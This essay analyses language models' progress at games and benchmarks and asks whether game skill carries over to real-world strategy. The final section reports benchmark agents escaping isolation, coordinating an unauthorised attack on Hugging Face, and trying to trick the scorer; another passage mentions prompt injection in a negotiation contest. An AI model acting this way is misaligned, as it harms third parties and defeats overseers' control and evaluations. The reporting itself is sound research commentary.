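A language model's weights don't change while it plays, so anything it learns in one game has to reach the next as text, either in its notes or in the summaries that compaction produces. EBR-bench normally triggers compaction at 250,000 tokens, which happens several times per playthrough.

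Repeated compaction can lose most lessons even if each summary keeps nearly all of them. Suppose a summary keeps a given lesson 95% of the time, and compaction happens three times per playthrough. A lesson from the first playthrough would then have to survive 24 compactions to reach the ninth, the first that counts, and would have a 0.95^24, or 29%, chance of doing so. Writing the lesson in the notes avoids this decay, but only if the model writes something useful and later reads it.

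Epoch hired Generality Labs, which audits benchmarks, to review EBR-bench in July. The auditors praised it as a game but thought it gave models a poor opportunity to learn. They found that models left contradictions in their notes and wrote down anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. A record of one bad encounter with a creature is less useful than a rule about when to deal with creatures first. Models playing Pokémon had similar trouble with false notes.

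Epoch added the two-playthrough comparison after the auditors asked for a test with less memory, and it fixed a bug in the game. It declined to make models reorganise their notes regularly, to warn them before compaction, or to align compaction with the breaks between games, because it considers managing notes and coping with compaction part of the ability it wants to measure. It also declined to give every model the same compaction method, because in real use each model would use its developer's method.

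The auditors also wanted many more playthroughs. Epoch tried 18 instead of ten, found little difference, and dropped the longer runs because of their cost. It tested those models before late September, and models that take better notes might benefit more from extra practice.

In August, Epoch compared a compaction threshold of 250,000 tokens with one near each model's limit. With the lower threshold, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, or nearly three objectives, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. The July strategy guide had made a difference of about the same size. Epoch says its simple set-up probably doesn't show the most that models can learn, but it prefers to test them with little help.

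Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) suggests that elaborate software isn't always necessary. It covers six kinds of task, including strategic games, in which a system can discover a pattern in past attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same with ordinary in-context learning (0.196), which relies on the text already in the model's context, as it did inside Anthropic's coding harness (0.185). The models leading the leaderboard are older than those that did well at Earthborne Rangers.

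### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, has 135 small turn-based games. One is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Players get no instructions and no stated goal, so they must try actions, work out the rules from what changes, guess what counts as winning and plan how to win. Each game has several levels, so a player who learns the rules early can use them later.

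The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains how the scoring works. Each level compares the model's number of actions with a human reference:

level score = (human actions / model actions)², up to a maximum of 1

A model that takes 100 actions on a level where the reference player took 10 scores 1% on that level, and later levels count for more. A total score of 62.7% could mean that a model finished every level with about 26% more actions than the reference, or that it matched the reference on some levels and failed others. At launch, the reference was the second-best of ten first-time players. People solved every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score only 48% on the public games.

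Scores rose from almost nothing within six months. R&D World reported 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6, the highest-scoring model at launch. ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private games in the table.

| Date (2026) | Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
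| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's, with retained reasoning and compaction | Public | 38.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (maximum reasoning) | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra (high reasoning) | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

### Which of Astra's scores counts

The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and keeps only the notes the model chooses to carry forward. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and compacts long conversations.

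OpenAI had complained in July about the standard harness, which discarded Sol's reasoning after every action. The model therefore had to work out the game again each turn from a list of moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest part of the record once it passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and replacing deletion with compaction almost tripled Sol's score on the public games and cut its output to a sixth. OpenAI adds that models can perform slightly worse when their context is nearly full, which may be why GPT-5.5 did better at Earthborne Rangers with earlier compaction.

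The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares Sol's 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but the scores come from different games, so OpenAI's result doesn't show that Sol was better. With the standard harness, Sol scored higher on the public games than on the semi-private ones.

François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, said developers should not use harnesses designed for the benchmark but may use general settings available to any customer, provided they report the settings and the cost. His concern about custom harnesses is supported by tests with Duke University, where Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Opus 5 running on the developer's own software. The score is self-reported, and it would be weaker evidence if it came from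 the 25 public games, which anyone can study in advance.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* now reports both of Astra's scores because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models from different companies under equal conditions, while the adapter tests how well a model plays with the memory features its developer built for it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports only the 99.9% score and claims that the model "saturates" the benchmark.

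Much of the progress came from the model, since Astra beat Sol by 55 points on the standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore goes too far in crediting the software for the higher score. The adapter contains no advice about the games, and Sol reached only 38.3% in July with much the same memory features, on games that seem to be easier for it.

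Memory still made a large difference. With the adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six levels of reasoning effort, including none. On the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, and most of the runs cost about twice as much. The harness alone changed Astra's best score by 37 percentage points, whereas an OpenAI spokesperson said in Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) that most evaluations vary by "a few percentage points" with the version of the model, the harness and the run.

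The higher figure is the better guide to whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game, because human players remember why they made their last move, while a model in the standard harness loses that reason unless it writes it down. The lower figure is better for comparing companies' models until every model has a comparable adapter.

With the adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize based that median on people who completed the level, so it is easier to beat than the second-best of ten. The result still surprised ARC Prize, which had expected models to need far more exploration than people even when they succeeded.

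Astra's notes help explain its success. It invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as `retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` for a sequence of changes to two mechanisms. The notes record rules, positions and unfinished plans, which are more useful later than an account of what happened. When another harness let Astra run code, it wrote programs to solve the mazes and checked the programs' predictions against the game.

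### What the reversals imply

Epoch's July finding held only for the models it tested, and the standard harness for ARC-AGI-3 understated some of what Sol could already do. On EBR-bench, newer models began to gain from practice even though Epoch rejected most of the help its auditors recommended. Epoch also changed the scoring and the prompt, so the July and October scores aren't strictly comparable. But those changes can't easily explain the gains from practice, because the two-playthrough and ten-playthrough runs use the same scoring rule.

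Models improved just as fast at a better-known card game. *AI systems are improving rapidly at Slay the Spire and its sequel* (Ou and Chen, 2026) reports that models that could barely win months earlier now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. But players have written a great deal about Slay the Spire, so this is weaker evidence of learning from scratch.

Both benchmarks cover short games. EBR-bench uses only the first five days of a campaign that lasts 20 to 25. A full campaign would test whether a model can give up an early objective for an advantage weeks later, and whether its notes remain useful over a much longer record. The ARC-AGI-3 games are smaller still, with fixed rules and a definite goal, and ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra's score makes the model a general intelligence.

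Neither benchmark has a live opponent. In Earthborne Rangers, a good way to deal with a creature keeps working, and in ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same position always has the same result. In poker, by contrast, a player who never bluffs may start bluffing once the other players notice. A model that had written "never bluffs" in its notes would then have to stop trusting a lesson that had been correct, which is harder than learning it.

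## How fast strategic skill has grown beside coding and mathematics

In some games, language models improved at least as quickly in 2026 as they did at coding and mathematics, and in others they hardly improved. In six months, they went from making almost no progress on unfamiliar puzzle games to beating the median person. Their best chess rating has risen little since February.

Judging how fast strategic skill has grown requires testing several generations of models on the same game with the same harness. Most game tests covered only one generation. Arenas, where models play one another, can cover several, but their ratings are easy to misread.

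### How an arena turns games into ratings

When two models meet, arenas commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, which underlies the Elo formula. It gives each model a strength, λ, and assumes that

chance that A beats B = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B)

A model of strength 3 should beat a model of strength 1 three times in four. An Elo rating expresses the same strength on a logarithmic scale, so a threefold ratio in strength is a gap of 400 × log10(3), or about 191 points. Software searches for the strengths that make the recorded results most likely. If A usually beats B, and B usually beats C, the fit predicts that A would beat C, even if A and C have never played each other.

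Ratings also depend on how games are scheduled. Google ranks models on Kaggle Game Arena by an all-play-all system, and Chessdom reported that the arena's August 2025 chess ratings came from more than 40 games between each pair of models. Clocktower Radio's paired games cancel out the advantage of playing the favoured side.

Games with more than two players need the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compares it to drawing balls from an urn without putting them back, where the first ball is the winner, the second is the runner-up, and stronger players tend to be drawn earlier. A player's chance of winning is its strength divided by the total strength of all players. In a game of seven equal players, each has a 14% chance. If one player has strength 3 and the other six have strength 1, the stronger player's chance is 3/9, or 33%.

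### Why most arena ratings say nothing about human level

Doubling every player's strength leaves these predictions unchanged, so an arena has to choose its scale arbitrarily. Clocktower Radio sets the average model at 1,500, however well the models play. If stronger models join, an old model's rating falls even though it plays as before.

Ratings on different scales can be confusing to compare, as with OpenAI's o3. Chessdom gave o3's estimated human rating after the August 2025 games as 1,686. Kaggle's ratings of February 2026 used a different scale, which set the weakest model to zero, and on it the same model had 1,009.

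An anchor, meaning an opponent of known strength, ties a pool's ratings to an outside scale. Suppose a model with an arena rating of 1,500 scores 64% against Maia-1100, a chess engine that plays like people rated about 1,100. By the Elo formula, the model is 100 points stronger than the engine, so its rating becomes 1,200 and every other rating in the pool also drops by 300 points. *ChessArena* (2026) reports that no model beat Maia-1100 in more than 800 games with 13 language models. A ranking of the 13 models alone would not have shown that even the top one played worse than an ordinary amateur.

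Fixed reference opponents work best when they are close to the models in strength. *Can a Large Language Model play chess?* used an opponent that moves at random. Because this opponent never changes, it suits comparisons over time. But every competent player beats it, so it can't distinguish a club player from a grandmaster.

Comparing models on one leaderboard is enough to measure growth, without calibrating their ratings against human players. Kelly's claim about the gain from Gemini 2.5 to Gemini 3 at chess required only this comparison. The Clocktower and Werewolf ratings can measure progress in the same way.

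### Agent Island

*Agent Island* (Connacher Murphy, Stanford, 2026) offers the widest comparison across model generations, with 999 games played by 49 models. The game is modelled on the television contest *Survivor*. Seven models play under anonymous names, and in each round they talk privately in pairs, make a pitch to the group and vote one player out. After five rounds, the five eliminated players choose the winner from the last two, so the finalists need votes from rivals they may have helped remove.

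Murphy fitted a Plackett–Luce model to the winners. These are the strengths of successive models from four companies:

| Company | Strengths, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | o3 1.50, GPT-5.2 3.10, GPT-5.3-Codex 2.86, GPT-5.4 2.52, GPT-5.5 5.64 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet 0.59, Sonnet 4.5 0.89, Opus 4.5 1.64, Opus 4.6 1.88, Opus 4.7 2.07 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.73, Gemini 3.1 Pro 1.13 |
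| DeepSeek | R1 (May 2025 version) 0.26, V3.2 0.56, V4 Pro 1.77 |

GPT-5.5 won 68 of its 152 games (45%), and the fit predicts that it would win 64% of contests against GPT-5.2 alone. Anthropic's models grew stronger with each release. Opus 4.7's strength is about 3.5 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a gain of roughly 220 Elo points in a little over a year.

OpenAI's models seem to have weakened slightly over three releases before GPT-5.5 more than doubled GPT-5.4's strength. The decline could be chance, because the 95% intervals for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 overlap widely. The evidence for the later gain is much stronger, because GPT-5.5's interval starts at 3.73 and GPT-5.4's ends at 3.60.

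Murphy also found that the eliminated players favoured finalists from their own company. When the two finalists came from different companies, a voter was 8.3 percentage points more likely to support the one from its own (95% interval 4.7 to 11.8). The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI finalists and 3.7 for Anthropic finalists, and only the OpenAI effect was clearly different from zero. Players couldn't see which company had built each model, so models may prefer arguments written in a style like their own.

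This favouritism breaks the scoring's assumption that a model is equally strong whoever else is playing. It is probably too small to explain OpenAI's lead. If one of the five voters is an OpenAI model and the other four are equally likely to vote either way, those four split evenly 37.5% of the time, so a 15.7-point preference adds about 6 points to the OpenAI finalist's chance of winning. The favouritism also cannot explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, since OpenAI built both.

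Murphy gave the models no reward for winning and thinks they might behave differently with more at stake.

### The MindGames competition

Teams at the NeurIPS conference in 2025 competed with agents they had built or trained themselves. *MINDGAMES* (2026), by the organisers and participants, covers 944 agents from 76 teams in four games:

- Colonel Blotto, in which two players secretly divide troops among several battlefields and the larger force takes each one
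- a three-player prisoner's dilemma with discussion before each round
- Codenames, in which a player gives one-word clues to help a teammate find the right words on a board
- Secret Mafia, a relative of Werewolf with six players

The organisers rated agents with TrueSkill, which estimates each player's skill and how uncertain that estimate is. A surprising result changes the estimate more than an expected one.

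Invalid actions can make ratings a less reliable measure of strategic skill. In the final stage, 50.3% of Secret Mafia games and 38.6% of Codenames games contained at least one invalid action, compared with 8.5% in Colonel Blotto and none in the prisoner's dilemma. An illegal clue immediately ended a Codenames game, so an agent could win because its opponent broke a rule. The organisers conclude that the Secret Mafia ranking partly reflects which agents survived other agents' errors.

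In the three games other than Secret Mafia, the most telling result came from In2AI, a team that used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the games. The model took first place in the division with no limit on model size, ahead of GPT-5 playing from a prompt. It beat the runner-up only narrowly (38.0 to 37.1), but GPT-5 was a far stronger general-purpose model. Another team's network, with only 6.8 million parameters, won 78.4% of its Colonel Blotto games after learning from language models.

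One season can't show a trend. The organisers have since frozen a set of strong agents that made few errors, so that future agents can play the same opponents.

### Games beside coding and mathematics

This section uses three measures of general progress. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR's tasks are mostly software work. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. FrontierMath Tier 4, also from Epoch, consists of research-level mathematics problems.

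METR (2026) found that the longest horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. The index figures come from Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* and its September post *GPT-6 Astra*. The FrontierMath figures come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The table lists results by model release date, except for Gemini 4 Carbon, which is listed by the date of its rating.

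| Measure | 2025 | First half of 2026 | July to November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess (Lichess-based rating) | 1,334 (o3), 1,963 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 2,178 (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 1,996 (GPT-6 Astra), 2,243 (Gemini 4 Carbon) |
| Blood on the Clocktower (Elo points, Claude Opus 4.6 = 0) | | 0 (Claude Opus 4.6), −150 (GPT-5.4) | 430 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| Earthborne Rangers | Lower than the 2026 models (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1) | Far below an expert's 20 of 21 (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8) | Average above the median human (leading models since GPT-6 Astra) |
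| ARC-AGI-3 (standard harness) | | 0.50% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 30.2% (Claude Opus 5), 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra) |
| METR time horizon | 60 minutes (Claude 3.7 Sonnet), 320 minutes (Claude Opus 4.5) | At least 16 hours (Claude Mythos Preview) | |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 150 (GPT-5) | | 167 (GPT-6 Astra) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (best model in July) | | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra) |

The figures in some rows of the table are less comparable than they look. Epoch corrected FrontierMath in June 2026 and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. It also changed the scoring of Earthborne Rangers. METR reduced its recent time-horizon estimates by up to 20% in March, after publishing the 2025 figures in the table.

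Chess ratings rose quickly at first, then more slowly. Gemini 3 Pro, released seven months after o3, would score about 97% against it. GPT-6 Astra, released ten months after Gemini 3 Pro, would score only 55% against that model. Gemini 4 Carbon may be stronger, but it had played too few games to distinguish its strength from Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Poker results also changed little in the spring, when GPT-5.5 lost only slightly less than GPT-5.3 had to the same program.

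Scores on Clocktower, Earthborne Rangers and ARC-AGI-3 jumped late, mostly with models released from July onwards. ARC-AGI-3's scoring exaggerates how sudden its jump was. Because the score squares a model's efficiency, each halving of the model's actions quadruples the score, for example from 1% to 4%, 16% and then 64%. Steady gains in efficiency would therefore barely move the score at first and then raise it sharply.

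In coding, the horizon grew at least sixteenfold in about a year, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Mythos Preview. There has been no similar growth in chess since February, but the gains in Clocktower and ARC-AGI-3 may well have matched the growth in coding.

### Earthborne Rangers against a general index

Epoch AI plots each model's score in the game Earthborne Rangers against its Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability, with a trend line showing the score the index predicts. A model above the line plays better than its general ability implies.

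The index has risen steadily, by about 14 points a year, which would add only about six points in the roughly five months between GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In those months, scores at Earthborne Rangers went from far below the expert's to a perfect 21 in more than half of Astra's attempts. A jump that large would have been hard to predict from the index's steady rise.

Some of the jump came from the powerful card that Epoch later banned, and changing the compaction setting alone can move a model across the line.

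### What explains the uneven pace

Training effort explains much of the difference between companies. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon on software tasks at 320 minutes, but its Kaggle chess rating was 236, far below the older o3's 1,009. The ability to do hours of software work evidently brought little skill at chess. Conversely, OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had an estimated chess rating of about 1,700 in 2023, when models could do almost no long tasks. Small models improve a great deal with practice on a particular game, as In2AI's did, and *ChessArena* found that fine-tuning brought an 8-billion-parameter model close to the performance of much larger reasoning models.

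A company could probably train a model to play better chess without improving its other skills. Chess progress may have slowed because companies have spent their effort on other tasks, but no company has published enough about its training to confirm this.

Changes of harness explain less, because the ARC-AGI-3 scores in the table all come from the standard harness and Patel used one harness for all his Clocktower games. A different harness can change a score a lot, as ARC Prize found with Astra, and more elaborate software can lower it. When one MindGames team gave its untrained model a module for memory and deduction, its win rate fell from 25% to 16.7%. After the team trained the model on games played by a stronger model, the same design won 45% of its games.

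Models have improved more at an obscure card game and at puzzle games whose test versions ARC Prize keeps private than at chess and poker, which have enormous literatures. If the gains came mainly from contamination, with models repeating what they had read, the opposite should have happened. Arenas also reduce the risk of contamination, as Murphy argues, because opponents adapt and there is no fixed set of answers to memorise. A model can still learn general tactics for Werewolf or poker from its training data.

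A better explanation for the late jumps is that newer models can follow a longer chain of exact steps. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* tested Astra without letting it write out any reasoning, and found that its time horizon was probably between 15 and 40 minutes. Forecasts based on data up to April 2026 had predicted that models would reach 30 minutes at the end of the decade. The gains were much larger on tasks that need sequential steps, such as puzzles, chains of look-ups and Sally–Anne tests, which ask what a person with a false belief will do.

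ARC-AGI-3 and Clocktower reward these skills because players have to track exactly a position or what each person knows and claims. The test does not prove causation, because Astra also improved in many other ways.

Better tracking helps less in chess, even though chess also demands exact tracking. Astra rated 1,996, no better than the 2,071 that Princeton's Queen team measured for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The chess harness gives the model the full position on every turn, and Astra already made very few illegal moves. The remaining difficulty is judging which legal move is best, a skill strong players learn from thousands of games.

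### Measures that have run out

Progress in coding and mathematics has become hard to compare with progress in games because the coding and mathematics tests no longer measure the strongest models well. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks and that new models may go unmeasured for some time. Astra solved nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, so that benchmark has little room to measure further progress.

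Mathematicians can still turn to unsolved problems. In *AI #196*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reported in November that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. According to him, Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. The claim is extraordinary and this account is second-hand, but if it is right, models have passed the best human work in a part of mathematics while still playing chess at club level.

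Language models can still improve a lot at chess. Leela's neural network, even without search, is more than 700 points above the best language model in the table. The slowdown in chess is therefore real, whereas a flat score of 98% or 99.9% doesn't show whether progress has stopped.

The game results above may already be out of date, because they don't include the newest models. OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, which matches Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's index, according to Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI #195*, and neither model appears in those results. Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects AI systems to beat any video game on Steam by 2027, according to Patel (2026) in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. That forecast covers thousands of games that nobody designed as tests, and most of them have no published walkthrough as thorough as Pokémon's.

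## Whether skill in games carries over to the real world

Suppose Ege Erdil is right and AI systems can beat any video game on Steam by 2027. It would still be an open question whether the same systems could help anyone win a price war, an election or a border dispute. The argument that they could needs four premises:

1. The skill is general, so whatever wins games also works on problems that no game designer has tidied up.
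2. Real conflicts reward this skill rather than some other one.
3. More skill keeps bringing larger gains, well beyond the level of the best people.
4. Nothing else, such as money, information, trust or slow feedback, sets a lower limit on the result.

Bostrom's fear of a system that outplans people in almost any contest is justified only if all four assumptions are nearly true. The more modest claim that better models give their users some edge in trading or bargaining can hold even if each is only partly true. Barak and Edelman mainly doubt that the gains keep growing, while Narayanan and Kapoor put more weight on the tools and knowledge that people already have.

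### Beating superhuman Go programs

A program can be far better than any person at a game and still lose to a simple trick. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play and searches before each move, as AlphaZero does. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) trained a second program only to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring and captures it, because KataGo misjudges whether the ring is safe. The attacker won 973 of 1,000 games, even when KataGo searched 4,096 steps per move.

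KataGo's developer responded by starting a small share of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original attacker then won 118 of 2,000 games against a version that did no search, and none of 400 against one that did. But further training of the attacker made the attack work again.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. A version of KataGo from May 2024, with much more practice on rings, lost 56% of its games to an attacker that built a larger ring, even at 65,536 steps of search, though KataGo needs only 64 to play at a superhuman level. Another attacker won 91% of its games against a version searching 512 steps, using a trick without rings in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing.

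For the second defence, researchers trained attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The final defender usually beat the earlier attackers, but a newly trained attacker, using less than 5% of the defender's computing, won 81% of its games against it at 512 steps. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, which also lost to rings. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only copies of itself may never explore the positions that would expose its mistake.

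Amateurs easily learn to recognise the ring of stones used in the attacks on KataGo, and a human expert has repeated those attacks. KataGo's results against ordinary opponents are therefore weak evidence of how it does against someone looking for a flaw, as opponents in real conflicts do.

The attackers could play as many games as they liked against an opponent that never changed. One reply is that this advantage is unrealistic, since a rival company or government doesn't offer itself for practice. But a language model on sale to the public comes close, because anyone can pay to probe it, as the contestant who used prompt injection in the MIT negotiation contest did. A model with fixed weights and no record of the loss will also fall for the same trick again, whereas a human negotiator is likely to be warier the next day.

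### What training on games teaches

A language model's skill in games might carry over to other problems, unlike that of KataGo, which plays only Go. Researchers have tested this by training models on games and then giving them other problems.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, had small models play copies of themselves at tic-tac-toe, a poker game with three cards, and a simple negotiation. The only reward was for winning. They then tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly of mathematics, and compared self-play with training the models to imitate 25,000 expert games. These are the average scores:

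| Model | Before training | After imitating expert games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The first three are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had little training in answering questions. They gained 8 to 10.5 points. The last two, which already had such training, gained 2.0 and 1.4.

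This pattern suggests that the games mostly brought out habits of orderly reasoning that other training also brings out. The game results support this too. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained Qwen3-4B won 18.7% of its games and the game-trained version won 59.5%, but the ordinary instruction-tuned version won 57.6% without this game training.

Liu and colleagues offer a more specific explanation, based on using GPT-4.1 to label the models' reasoning. Working through cases one by one was about as common in the mathematics answers (71%) as in the games (72%). Calculating expected values, a more strategic technique, appeared in 78% of games but only 28% of mathematics answers.

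Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, reran SPIRAL's code on the 4-billion-parameter model and got mixed results. On AMC-23, a school mathematics competition, the trained model scored 45%, below the untrained model's 50%, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported a rise from 42.4% to 61.6%. The rerun did reproduce the gain on another mathematics benchmark, where scores rose from about 24% to 42%.

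AMC-23 scores in the rerun differ by multiples of 2.5 points, which implies 40 questions. The drop was therefore two questions, and the standard error of a score near 50% is about 8 points. The test is too small to refute the original result or to confirm a modest gain.

Feng and colleagues got larger gains by also rewarding the model when GPT-4 judged its reasoning to be abstract and to develop from turn to turn. Their model scored 60% on AMC-23. Some of that improvement may come from GPT-4's preferences about reasoning rather than from the games.

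In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) ran a fairer comparison by giving one small model the same amount of training on 100 game tasks, 100 mathematics problems or 100 coding problems. They then tested it on Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles and short problems. The untrained model scored 56.0%, the code-trained one 59.0%, the mathematics-trained one 62.3% and the game-trained one 63.5%, a lead of 1.2 points over mathematics (95% interval 0.4 to 2.0). On harder mathematics and real software tasks, the changes were inconclusive.

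The size of a reported gain can also depend on how success is measured. In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026), training on logic puzzles alone raised a model's score on a very hard mathematics benchmark from 16% to 36%, with a problem counted as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. If all the problems were equally hard, the chance of success on a single attempt would have risen from about 0.5% to 1.4%.

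General habits of reasoning evidently do not replace knowledge of a field, and chess shows how this limits transfer. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained small models on chess puzzles, rewarding each move according to its quality. The models levelled off at 25% to 30% correct, while human experts solve 60% to 80%. Training on 1,000 examples of o3's reasoning didn't help. None of the models could work out what the board would look like after a few moves, so Hwang and colleagues blame missing knowledge of chess rather than poor reasoning.

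Transfer from mathematics to other fields is also uneven. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) examined more than 20 models that did well at mathematics and found that only some had improved in other fields. Transfer beyond the field of training "remains actively debated", according to *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026).

These experiments did not measure whether training on games makes a model better at bargaining with people, forecasting or running a business, which are the outcomes that matter most to the argument. A defender of the argument can reply that games may only reveal a general skill rather than cause it. In that case, models that are good at games should also do well in open situations.

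### Forecasting real events

Among the open-ended settings where language models have competed with skilled people, forecasting tournaments have the best scoring. Entrants give probabilities for events that haven't happened yet, so nobody can have memorised the answers.

In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) announced that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI models, and projected that the models would pass them by mid-2027. Progress since then seems to have been faster than projected. In July the Forecasting Research Institute found AI systems level with superforecasters, the people with the best records, on its own changing set of questions. On 5 September an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

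Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) calls the tournament wins "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". Its author works with Preseen, one of the competing AI companies, so he has no obvious reason to understate them. The companies' trading profits are harder to interpret. A developer at Preseen turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market for bets on events. That is the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, but with so many traders, the best returns will include those of the luckiest. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* acknowledges that another founder's stock-market gains could be luck, though its author believes the claims.

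These systems are more elaborate than plain chatbots. Some use models from several companies to research different parts of a question and then debate the answer. One company, Mantic, adds data that ordinary models can't easily access. Developers can also rerun a system on past questions, with the outcomes hidden from it, and revise its instructions until it does better.

Telling the Future attributes the systems' success mainly to speed. An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take the author a week, such as reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He thinks its judgement is generally worse than a person's, but that judgement matters less to forecasting than he used to believe. If he is right, forecasting rewards breadth of research, which chess and poker don't test. The tournaments would then be good evidence that AI systems can be useful in the real world, but weak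 evidence that skill at games makes them useful.

Strategists also need conditional forecasts, such as whether a rival will cut its prices if we cut ours first, because most strategic choices depend on them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts there still thought the systems were behind the top superforecasters.

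### How much skill can win against luck

Suppose that luck alone decides a share q of contests, as if by a coin toss, and that the more skilful side wins the rest. A player who is always the more skilful then wins

1 − q/2

of all contests. If luck decides 80% of them, even a perfect player wins only 60%. Someone who already wins 55% can gain at most five points, however much better they become.

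A small edge adds up over many contests. A player with a 60% chance of winning each of 100 independent contests has about a 97% chance of winning more than half. This favours traders, who make many small bets and soon learn the results. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky says hedge funds are normally the quickest to buy AI forecasts because they can act fast if they expect to make money. A government in a border crisis has only one contest, so it can't build up a small edge this way.

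A supporter of the argument could answer that AI systems can create more contests, for example by negotiating thousands of contracts at once. That works for sales, but elections can't be repeated often enough for a small edge to show. A better answer is that some of what looks like luck is missing information. A card that an opponent has already drawn is unknown but not random, and research can sometimes reveal the equivalent in business. A system that reads every filing and newsletter therefore lowers q, but can't reduce it to zero.

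### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking benchmark on tens of thousands of its agents, each meant to work in isolation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that roughly 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 then joined an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, and they tried to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them.

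The agents organised themselves, sending more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, dividing the work and agreeing on signals for stopping one another. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to the coordinator. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the group. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone.

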